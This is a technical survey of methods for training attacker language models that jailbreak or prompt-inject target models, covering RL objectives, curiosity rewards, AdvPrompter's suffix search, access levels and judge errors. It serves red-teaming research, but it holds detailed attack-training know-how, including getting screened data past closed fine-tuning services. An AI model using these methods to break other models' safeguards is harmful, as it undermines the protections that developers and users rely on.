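# Training Attacker Models for Red Teaming on Open Weights and Through Closed Fine-Tuning Services

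## What it takes to train an attacker model

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to disregard commands from anyone other than the user. This training always misses something. In red teaming, testers look for these gaps by writing inputs meant to make the model misbehave, so that the developer can measure and fix them. Testing by hand is slow and expensive and misses some weaknesses, so researchers began using a second language model to write the inputs.

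An attacker model is a language model trained to write inputs meant to make another model, the target, fail. Some attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the target to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Others write prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material the target reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Both kinds of attack need a judge to decide whether the target failed. The judge may be a trained classifier, another language model with a scoring guide, or a few lines of code that check whether the target carried out the injected command.

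### One training round

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that later work has mostly kept. An attacker generates test questions, the target replies to each, and a classifier flags the harmful replies. In that paper, the target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the classifier was a much smaller model trained to recognise offensive text.

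In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues train an attacker starting from Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. In each round the attacker receives an instruction from a training set of 36,220. The instruction names a goal, such as getting the target to write malware, and gives either a specific example of the goal or a suggested way to disguise it. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model compares the answer with a rubric that a larger model wrote for that goal. The reward takes one of three values: low if the attacker's output is too malformed to extract an attack from, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make prompts like the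 high-scoring ones more likely.

The target usually stays fixed during training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes one mode that trains the attacker against a frozen target and another that alternates between updating the attacker and the target.

### Prompting, imitation and reward

An ordinary language model can act as an attacker without any training. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that gives the model written instructions to act as a red teamer. After each failed attempt, PAIR shows it the target's reply and a judge's score so that it can try again. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of a benchmark's requests and Claude 2 on none. Because the attacker's weights never change, it loses whatever it works out in one conversation when the next begins, whereas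 a trained attacker applies what worked for one goal to others.

Training can make an attacker model much more effective. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote prompt injections against GPT-4o, and none of them worked. After training with GPT-4o as one of its two targets, the same model succeeded on 98% of the test goals. But the untrained model didn't revise its attacks based on the target's responses, as PAIR does, so these results don't show how training compares with iterative search.

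The two main ways to train an attacker are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example outputs. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, found that 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply, and fine-tuned the attacker on questions from that set. This approach is simple, but it requires examples of attacks that work. Reinforcement learning requires only scores. The model produces its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Starting from their fine-tuned attacker, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the rate of offensive replies above 40%.

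This kind of training typically makes the attacker repeat itself. In the most successful run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept using one pattern that worked. The researchers partly remedied this with a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. A weaker penalty brought more offensive replies but less variety.

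Neither form requires retraining the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total. This reduction is a large part of why a university group can train an attacker.

### Two gradients

Training works by computing a gradient, which measures how a small change to each adjustable number would change the score. Discussions of attacker models often treat two different gradients as one, which causes much of the confusion about what access an attacker needs.

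Every method that trains an attacker needs the gradient with respect to the attacker's own weights. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard reinforcement learning objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z))\right],$$

where the attacker π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, the target returns a response y, and R(y) is the judge's score. The second term is the KL penalty, with weight β. Leave that term aside and write θ for the attacker's weights. The gradient of the expected score is then

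$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x|z)\right].$$

The only gradient on the right-hand side is that of the log-probability the attacker assigns to its own prompt. The update uses the target's response and the judge's score, so it doesn't require access to the internals of the target or the judge. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler still, since the update doesn't use the target once the examples exist.

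The other gradient is computed through the target, back to the text of the prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses this gradient to shortlist token replacements in a suffix, tries a sample of them on the target and keeps the best. GCG doesn't train an attacker model, and its output is a string.

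*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) passes gradients from the judge's score back through the frozen judge and the frozen target, and in one variant uses them to update an attacker's weights. Sampling a token at random has no gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation. Training used prompts of six tokens and responses of four. About 19% of that attacker's prompts were both unique and successful, against 12% for the reinforcement learning baseline. The gradient through the target can therefore help to train an attacker, but it is not necessary, since Wen and colleagues' attacker reached its 98% without it.

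### What the trainer can see of the target

A trainer can have one of three levels of access to the target model. White-box access provides the target's parameters, and therefore its gradients, which GCG requires. Gray-box access provides the probabilities that the target assigns to possible outputs. This is enough to train AdvPrompter, an attacker that Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) present in *AdvPrompter*, because the training measures how likely the target is to begin a compliant answer and does not differentiate through the target. With black-box access, the trainer can only send text and read the target's replies, as an ordinary customer of a commercial model can, and this is enough for PAIR. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies the three methods the same way.

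All of this concerns access to the target, which is independent of access to the attacker. For example, Wen and colleagues had full control of their attacker's weights but saw only the responses of their target, GPT-4o.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of goals the attacker reaches at least once in k attempts at each. It reflects the threat better because a real attacker can try again and needs only one success.

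If each attempt at each goal independently has a 20% chance of success, ASR@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If instead attempts always succeed on 20 of the 100 goals and never on the other 80, the ASR is still 20%, but ASR@5 is also 20%. When attempts are independent, repetition makes even weak attacks likely to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400.

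Real attackers fall between these extremes. Against Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, AdvPrompter had an ASR@1 of 33.4% and an ASR@10 of 87.5% on test goals. Ten independent attempts, each with a 33.4% chance of success, would have given about 98%. Part of the shortfall is expected because some goals are harder than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models this by giving each request its own probability of success. Attempts can also resemble one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which a hundred attempts per goal used the same prompt on a target set to answer deterministically, so they differed only through stray variation in the computation. It recommends counting the distinct responses the attempts produced.

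Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 100 examples, Llama Guard, the judge they chose, flagged 7% of harmless exchanges as jailbreaks and missed 47% of real jailbreaks. If false alarms were independent across attempts, a target that produced nothing harmful in ten attempts would still have a 52% chance of being marked as jailbroken.

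Percentages from different papers are therefore seldom comparable. The 98% against GPT-4o comes from code that checks whether the target carried out an injected command. AdvPrompter's 87.5% allows ten attempts, and its default judge searches the reply for phrases typical of a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which system is safer, rest on comparisons of this kind. A comparison within one paper that uses the same goals, judge and number of attempts is much more informative.

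### What open weights give the trainer

Most published attacker models start from open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain. Open weights are used partly for convenience and partly because they give the trainer several freedoms.

Training an attacker involves choosing a loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Wen and colleagues deleted the KL penalty because it slowed their attacker down. Hong and colleagues added terms that reward unfamiliar prompts, while AdvPrompter alternates between searching for good suffixes and supervised fine-tuning on the ones it finds. Someone who controls the training code can easily make any of these changes, but they are impossible on a service that offers one fixed method with no setting for them.

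The trainer can also train the attacker against any target, including a closed one. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama attacker with LoRA against GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model reached through a commercial interface, alongside an easier open target. The choice of target matters because success against one may not carry over to another. When Wen and colleagues trained only against a small Llama model, their attacker succeeded every time on that model and never on GPT-4o.

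Training an attacker also requires a dataset of harmful requests and attempts to get them answered. Providers' content filters are designed to catch this sort of material, but no provider screens it when trainers use their own machines.

Training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, which can be the starting point for training on a harder task. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, an attacker trained on single prompts becomes the initial model for one that conducts whole conversations. Other teams can run the same checkpoint on their own systems, and its owner can run it later on a new target.

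Finally, the trainer can begin with a model that does not refuse. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 without chat training. Some evidence suggests that refusal makes a model a worse attacker. As a prompted attacker in PAIR, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time, while two open models succeeded 78% and 88% of the time. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training hurt it, though they also blame trouble with output formatting. But training can remove refusal. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately chose a safety-trained model and still turned it into an effective attacker, so starting with a base model that never refuses seems helpful but not necessary.

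With a closed fine-tuning service, the provider trains its own model on the customer's data, using methods the provider has chosen, and keeps the weights. The customer needs no hardware and may get a stronger starting model. Training requires only black-box access to the target, as shown above, and the provider can compute the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights on its own hardware. The open question is how many of the trainer's other needs such a service can meet: a choice of loss, a target in the training loop, unscreened data, access to the checkpoint, and a base model that doesn't refuse to write attacks.

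## Curiosity-driven red teaming: rewarding prompts that are new

Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that drew an offensive reply from its target more than 40% of the time, mostly by asking what someone would do if they were invisible. A developer learns little from an attacker that keeps finding the same weakness, because fixing that weakness leaves the others in place. Much of the later work has therefore tried to make attackers' prompts more varied without lowering their success rate.

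The attacker and the target ran on the same 280-billion-parameter model with different prompts. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so a question that drew a flagrantly offensive reply earned a much higher reward than one that drew a borderline reply. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3.

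Perez and colleagues tried three strengths of the KL penalty. Between the strongest and the weakest, the share of replies that were offensive rose from 13.9% to 42.3%, while the share of three-word sequences in the attacker's questions that were distinct fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. Questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time, and 69.1% of their three-word sequences were distinct. So the attacker roughly matched people at the strongest setting, and each weaker penalty made its questions more successful but less varied.

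The same thing happens with much smaller models. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with an attacker based on GPT-2 Large and compared six ways of producing questions. Reinforcement learning from the best fine-tuned starting point drew offensive replies most often (69%) and produced the most repetitive questions.

### Why maximising reward narrows the attacker

Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and it follows from the objective. If an attacker writes each possible prompt x with probability π(x), its expected reward is the weighted average Σ π(x)R(x). An average can't exceed its largest value, so the attacker maximizes its expected reward by always writing the highest-scoring prompt. If one prompt scores 0.90 and a thousand others score 0.89, the optimal attacker writes only the first. Even when many prompts tie for the highest score, using several of them yields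 no more reward than using one, and training reinforces whichever ones the attacker happens to sample first.

The KL penalty softens this, but at a price. The attacker that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight β has a known form:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose β is 0.001. A score advantage of just 0.01 then multiplies a prompt's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty does almost nothing to prevent collapse. If β is 0.1, the same advantage multiplies it by only 1.1, which preserves variety, but even complete success makes a prompt only 22,000 times more likely relative to one that fails completely. The reference model may well assign an unusual attack a probability millions of times lower than that of an ordinary question, in which case the attacker will still hardly ever write it.

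*PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers against prompt-injection defences, explains the problem by splitting the penalty into two parts. The first rewards randomness, which helps an attacker find rare weaknesses. The second pulls the attacker toward the reference model, a general-purpose model that has not learned effective attacks. *PISmith* keeps only the first part.

### The objective, term by term

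Hong and colleagues treat collapse as a failure of exploration. Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same problem in robots and game-playing agents, which tend to stop exploring once they find something that pays. One remedy is curiosity-driven exploration, which adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In red teaming, the unfamiliar thing is a prompt unlike those the attacker wrote earlier in training. The full objective is

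$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The first two terms, the judge's score (between 0 and 1) and the KL penalty (with β set to 0.001), are standard.

The third term is an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. −log π(x|z) is large when the attacker gave its own prompt a low probability, so the bonus favours attackers that spread their probability over many prompts. The KL penalty also contains a small entropy term, so the two terms together reward randomness with a weight of 0.011 and closeness to the reference model with a weight of 0.001. Hong and colleagues' method was thus already close to *PISmith*'s solution.

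Randomness alone isn't enough, since an attacker could choose at random among the same fifty prompts throughout training. The last term therefore adds two novelty rewards that compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far. The first rewards new wording by subtracting the prompt's SelfBLEU score, which measures how many of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in earlier prompts. The second rewards new meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and the reward falls as the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the earlier ones rises. Each novelty reward has a weight of 1.

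The paper's formula for the embedding reward sums similarity over all earlier prompts, but the method almost certainly uses the mean. After 40,000 prompts with an average similarity of 0.2, a sum would subtract 8,000 from a judge score that never exceeds 1. Hong and colleagues also say both novelty rewards have the same range as the judge's score, which is true only if the embedding reward is a mean.

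Suppose, ignoring the other terms, that the reward is the judge's score minus the prompt's mean similarity to earlier prompts. A repeated prompt with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. A new prompt with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the new prompt, even though its score from the judge is lower. As the attacker repeats the new prompt, its similarity to earlier prompts rises and its advantage shrinks.

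However, the advantage can shrink very slowly, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiveR-CT*. Suppose the record already holds 10,000 prompts, and the attacker finds a new one with a mean similarity of 0.2. Writing that prompt another hundred times raises the mean similarity only to about 0.21, because the copies are a tiny part of the record. The attacker can therefore keep repeating an unusual prompt with almost no added penalty. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with the 16 earlier ones most similar to it, so the penalty reaches its maximum after 16 copies.

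Curiosity-driven training requires no further access to the target, but it has more requirements on the attacker's side. The novelty rewards require a scoring function that stores every earlier prompt, and the entropy bonus and KL penalty require the probabilities the attacker assigns to its own output.

### Experiments on small and medium-sized targets

Hong and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 as their attacker using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model's output probabilities. This attacker has 137 million parameters, about two thousand times fewer than the one Perez and colleagues used.

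In the first task, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, continued the text, and a hate-speech classifier scored the continuation. In the second task, the attacker saw a numbered list of three ordinary instructions and wrote the fourth. The targets were GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, both trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish in this task to keep the prompts close to what a real user might type.

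The paper compares curiosity-driven red teaming with four baselines. Two trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, one using only the judge's score and the KL penalty, and the other adding a reward for variety in the target's responses. The other two prompted the attacker without training it, one with examples of successful attacks and one without.

On film reviews, the curious attacker drew toxic text about as often as the other reinforcement learning attackers, but its prompts were much more varied. Against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, it also drew toxic responses more often than the others. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to find against these two models, so an attacker that explores more is more likely to find them. Rewarding variety in the responses worked less well, since an attacker can get many different responses with nearly the same prompt.

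The largest differences came from a later test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closed model. From 120,000 attempts, curiosity-driven training produced around 50,000 distinct prompts whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Plain reinforcement learning produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs that differed only in their random seed.

These numbers are so large partly because of the counting method. Prompts count as distinct if they differ by even one character, and the count includes every prompt the attacker generated during training, whereas most evaluations sample from the finished attacker. This method makes sense for collecting test cases, because the developer can use all of those prompts, but it is a weaker measure of how varied the finished attacker's prompts are.

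Hong and colleagues also tested whether simpler changes were enough on the film-review task. A heavier KL penalty increased diversity but lowered the success rate, and no weight they tried matched the curious attacker on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as high as 2.0, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, also increased diversity, but much less than the novelty rewards did.

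Hong and colleagues tested the reward terms separately and together. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and variety of meaning but had no effect on variety of wording. The SelfBLEU reward improved both kinds of variety, and the embedding reward also helped. All three together gave the most diversity, with a similar success rate. However, raising the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 1 reduced success considerably.

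### The 196 prompts against Llama 2

Hong and colleagues report that their small attacker model found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic output. Meta's own tests had found no toxic responses. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to try for five minutes each, and none of their 100 prompts drew a response that scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

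The responses printed in the paper don't support this claim. The main text shows four, which the classifier rated 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. In one, the attacker asks about the best time "you" ever had playing college football, and Llama 2 politely replies that college football is not a real or possible activity. In another, Llama 2 says that a child can't do anything for a parent. The appendix prints eleven examples, one of them repeated from the main text. The classifier gave its highest score, 99%, to a response there saying that cats can't be friends with humans. Of the fourteen different responses, one plays along with a garbled prompt about a man who is a dog, and the other thirteen politely correct a question that Llama 2 treats as nonsensical.

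The appendix also shows that these corrections come from the standard instructions Llama 2 was given in the experiment. The instructions told it to be safe and respectful and, if a question made no sense, to explain why instead of answering. A small GPT-2 model writes many questions that make no sense, and Llama 2 responded to them by explaining why.

The choice of judge probably explains the high scores. For this experiment, Hong and colleagues switched to a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset for teaching classifiers to recognise implicit hate speech. Such speech often consists of calm statements that some group lacks an ability or a quality. Llama 2's corrections have the same form. It says that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences, that children can't make decisions, and that cats aren't sentient. Many of these statements are false, and a developer would want to know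 that the model makes them, but they are failures of common sense rather than toxic statements.

The paper checks for overfitting to the judge, but only on responses from Dolly. On those responses, the main hate-speech classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other classifiers. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 3,000 responses from each method. The classifier flagged 44.5% of these responses as toxic, but GPT-4 labeled nearly half of those non-toxic (20.9 percentage points), even though its instructions defined toxicity broadly enough to include anything impolite or scary. The paper reports a precision of 0.71, but the published table gives that figure only if non-toxic is treated as the positive class. For responses flagged as toxic, precision is 0.53.

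So even on Dolly, which often did produce toxic text, about half of the judge's positives were doubtful. The 196 prompts are weaker evidence. If the Llama 2 run was as long as the others, it produced about 40,000 prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless responses would then have reported about 200 "successes" if Llama 2 had never produced toxic text.

### How an attacker learns its judge's errors

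Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because the attacker adapts to whatever the judge rewards. A false alarm that scores 0.94 reinforces the prompt that produced it as much as a real failure with the same score. If the judge reliably flags some kind of harmless response, the attacker will learn to elicit it.

The risk grows as the target gets safer. Take the same judge, which wrongly flags one harmless response in 200, and 40,000 prompts. A target that really fails 30% of the time gives 12,000 real successes and 140 false alarms, so training mostly strengthens real attacks. A target that fails once in 10,000 attempts gives 4 real successes and 200 false alarms, so 98% of the reward for success comes from the judge's errors. (Real successes this rare are also hard to learn from, which is the problem RL-Hammer addresses.)

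Novelty rewards don't stop an attacker from exploiting a quirk of the judge, and may even hide the problem. Once an attacker has found that questions with a broken premise score well, the novelty rewards push it to write new ones, about cats, cooks, college football and the men of Spain. These prompts score as highly varied in wording and meaning, although they all exploit the same quirk.

It is unclear how far this happened with Llama 2. The appendix lists the ToxiGen classifier under evaluation but doesn't specify whether it also supplied the reward during training. If it did, the attacker probably learned to provoke its false alarms. Otherwise, the classifier flagged some harmless responses as toxic among the many it scored. Either way, the 196 prompts are mainly evidence about the classifier.

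Zhao and colleagues showed the effect more directly. They rescored the responses to prompts that several attackers had written during training, using a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of the plain reinforcement learning attacker fell sharply. The drop was also larger for attackers trained to reach a higher success rate on the first classifier.

In *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), the toxicity classifier gave gibberish arbitrary scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, so an attacker could earn some reward without writing a working attack. Two attackers trained on the classifier's score alone drifted into gibberish and produced no successful attacks. When the researchers set the reward to zero for any prompt containing very improbable words, the same two methods found 67 and 108 distinct attacks.

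Judges can pick up such quirks from accidents in their training data. The classifier of Perez and colleagues was trained on conversations in which a human adversary always spoke first, so it rated opening messages as more offensive. When the researchers added an opening "Hello" before the attacker's questions, the share it flagged fell by a factor of 3.5. This affected only their measurements of the questions, not the reward, but an attacker in training would exploit a similar quirk in how a judge scores replies. Simpler judges, such as the search for refusal phrases that AdvPrompter uses by default, also make errors.

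Perez and colleagues advised having other classifiers or people confirm what a flawed classifier flags. That is still the best protection, along with scoring the final results with a judge that wasn't used in training. Reading fourteen of the Llama 2 responses, which takes about two minutes, would have revealed the problem.

### The search for variety after curiosity

Later methods change what the attacker maximises. *DiveR-CT* treats the judge's score as a threshold, so an attack that scores 0.96 is no better than one that scores 0.83. Once the average score is high enough, the attacker gains only from novelty. The weight on the judge's score adjusts automatically during training, whereas Hong and colleagues' fixed weights suit some targets better than others. When Zhao and colleagues ran the curious attacker with its default weights against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, its success rate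 fell drastically.

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising reward. In the simplest version, prompts that score 0.9 and 0.7 would appear in a ratio of nine to seven, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually produce only the first. Because the method is sensitive to its settings, they then collect the good prompts it found and train a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. *Stable-GFlowNet* makes training steadier by comparing pairs of prompts, which removes the need to estimate the total reward over all possible prompts.

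*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the task into two steps. A language model first generates thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward when an attempt differs in style from its earlier ones. The researchers had to penalise long prompts because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different by adding arbitrary text.

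*DiveR-CT*, *Stable-GFlowNet* and the OpenAI work each re-ran curiosity-driven training for comparison. The table gives each attacker's success rate and a measure of its diversity, but the three diversity measures are not comparable.

| Test by | Measure of diversity | Plain reinforcement learning | Curiosity | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Variety of wording, 0 to 1 | 89%, 0.04 | 87%, 0.57 | 87%, 0.75 |
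| Beutel and colleagues | Variety of style | 96%, 0.05 | 69%, 0.21 | 79%, 0.48 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Distinct attacks among 1,024 | 92%, 3 | 37%, 4 | 93%, 134 |

Each test comes from researchers who invented a competing method and so had more reason to tune their own attacker than the older one. Yet curiosity greatly increased variety in the first test and barely changed it in the last, probably in part because the groups counted different prompts. Zhao and colleagues stayed close to the original set-up, which counts prompts from the whole of training, while the other two groups sampled from finished attackers. An attacker that moves from one kind of prompt to the next can produce varied prompts over the whole of training and still repeat itself at any given moment.

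Automatic measures may also overstate the prompts' variety. Beutel and colleagues found that the curious attacker's prompts scored fairly well on diversity but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning attackers that write prompt injections can also satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. Its method therefore keeps a dictionary of the strategies an attacker has used and rewards prompts that the dictionary doesn't yet cover.

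Recent results suggest the problem is still unsolved. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for prompts that differed from a reference set, their attacker did slightly worse on familiar kinds of goals and better on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, however, training collapsed for reasons they couldn't explain. Another approach is to keep changing the target so that old attacks stop working. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the target during training delayed the attacker's loss of diversity, but the benefit was gone by the 24th iteration.

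## AdvPrompter: learning to write adversarial suffixes

Hong and colleagues' attacker could write prompts on any subject, since any prompt that drew a toxic reply counted as a success. But someone who wants to jailbreak a model usually has a particular request that the model refuses. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of text to add after the request, but it needs a new search of about 20 minutes for every request. Paulus and colleagues trained an attacker model, AdvPrompter, to predict the suffix instead. It takes one or two seconds to write a suffix for a request that wasn't in its training data.

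This approach is an example of amortised optimisation. The trainer runs a large number of searches once, during training, and the resulting model then handles new cases of the same kind with very little computation. GCG already had a mode that reduced the computation per request, which optimises a single "universal" suffix over many requests and then adds it to every new one. But a universal suffix can't adapt its grammar or meaning to each request, whereas AdvPrompter's suffixes continue the sentence that the request began.

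### The loss

For a request x, a suffix q and a desired answer y, the attacker's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t}\frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{t}\log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x,q_{<t}).$$

The first term is small when the target is likely to give the desired answer, which is the request reworded as the opening of a compliant reply. For example, "Write a tutorial on" becomes "Sure, here is a tutorial on". The factor 1/t gives the first few tokens the most weight, which helps because a reply that starts with "Sure" tends to keep complying. Raising the probability of the first token from 1% to 50% lowers the loss by 3.9, while the same increase for the tenth token lowers it by 0.39.

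The second term rewards readable suffixes, scored by their probability under Llama-2-7b without chat training, the same base model the attacker starts from. GCG's suffixes look like random characters, so a defender can block them by filtering out text with high perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the base model would be choosing among at each step. In attacks on the chat model Vicuna-7b, GCG's universal suffixes had a perplexity of about 91,000, compared with 12 for AdvPrompter's.

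The paper gives λ as 100, which can't be right if λ multiplies the readability term, as in the formula. Halving a candidate token's probability would then add 69 to the loss, far more than the target model's term normally varies, so the target would have almost no effect on the search. In practice, the weight probably multiplies the target's term. That would also explain why Llama-2-7b-chat, the hardest target, had both the largest weight (150) and the least readable suffixes.

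A bigger weakness is that the loss measures only how a reply begins. Three of AdvPrompter's inventors later worked on this problem with Zhu, Amos and colleagues. Their method, AdvPrefix, chooses a different opening for each target. They point out that the usual "Sure, here is" often leads to incomplete or unrealistic answers, and that its rigid wording makes the search harder. Replacing GCG's standard opening raised its success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80% under a stricter judge.

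### Search, then imitate

Training alternates between finding good suffixes and teaching the attacker to write them.

The search builds a suffix one token at a time until it reaches 30 tokens. At each step, the trainer samples 48 candidate tokens from the attacker's predictions. It adds each candidate to the suffix so far, measures the probability the target assigns to the desired answer, and computes the loss. Keeping only the best token at each step often leads to a poor suffix, so the search keeps four partial suffixes, chosen at random with a strong preference for low loss.

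The finished suffix goes into a buffer of 256 examples that prioritises suffixes that worked and those with a low loss. The attacker then trains on samples from the buffer by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using LoRA at rank 8. Ten passes through the 312 training requests, in batches of eight, make 390 rounds of search and fine-tuning. Each round improves the attacker's proposals, which lets the next search find better suffixes.

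The two steps also follow from the mathematics. Paulus and colleagues want the attacker weights θ that minimise the loss of the attacker's own suffixes. They treat the suffix as a separate variable and add a penalty for suffixes that the attacker would be unlikely to write:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\min_{q}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) - \lambda\log p_\theta(q\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising over q with θ fixed is the search. Minimising over θ with q fixed is supervised fine-tuning on the suffixes found, because the loss term no longer depends on θ. The penalty keeps the search from producing suffixes too unlike the attacker's usual output for it to learn to imitate.

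The search is modelled on AutoDAN, a 2023 method that also writes readable suffixes token by token. (Another attack from the same year has the same name but uses a genetic algorithm.) AutoDAN uses gradients through the target to pick candidates, tests 512 of them, and repeats this about four times for each token, making 2,048 tests. AdvPrompter tests 192 candidates per token, 48 for each of the four partial suffixes kept in the experiments, so it needs about one eleventh as many tests. Paulus and colleagues report a fortyfold saving because they count only the 48 candidates for a single partial suffix.

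At the start of training, when the attacker's proposals are no better than any language model's, this search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN. Later it matches or beats AutoDAN. Paulus and colleagues also replaced AutoDAN's gradient step with a trained attacker's proposals. On a sample of 20 requests, the hybrid succeeded at least about as often as the original and ran roughly ten times faster. A trained attacker can therefore also guide a search, if the user is willing to wait for a stronger attack.

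### Why the attacker isn't trained directly

Skipping the search and adjusting the attacker's weights directly to lower the loss of the suffixes it writes would be simpler, but one obstacle is that sampling a token has no gradient. Wichers and colleagues got around this with the smooth approximation, but their prompts had only six tokens.

Longer suffixes bring a second difficulty because each token depends on all those before it. An update that improves the third token, for example, also changes the context for the next 27. Paulus and colleagues compare this to a robot arm with many joints, where every joint has to keep correcting for the movements of those before it. The problem becomes easy if each segment's final position is given in advance. Supervised fine-tuning does the equivalent for suffixes by training the attacker to predict each token of a finished suffix from the earlier tokens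 in that suffix.

Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a gradient through the tokens either. They used PPO, as Hong and colleagues had, with a reward of one minus the target's term in the loss. As a check, they first trained on a single request, and PPO found a suffix that jailbroke Vicuna-7b. On the whole training set, however, the loss fell only a little and the success rate didn't improve.

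They blame the large number of possible tokens at each step, about 32,000, and the rarity of suffixes that work. The first explanation is doubtful, since Hong and colleagues' GPT-2 attacker chose from about 50,000 tokens and learned well. The second is more convincing, although the reward in this experiment varied even among suffixes that failed. The test covered one target and one group of settings, so it shows little more than that this version of PPO failed. Wen and colleagues reached 98% against GPT-4o using reinforcement learning with a different algorithm and a stronger starting model.

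### What training requires from each model

AdvPrompter's training computes gradients only for the small LoRA matrices added to the attacker, so gray-box access to the target is enough. Skipping gradient computation for the target also saves time and memory.

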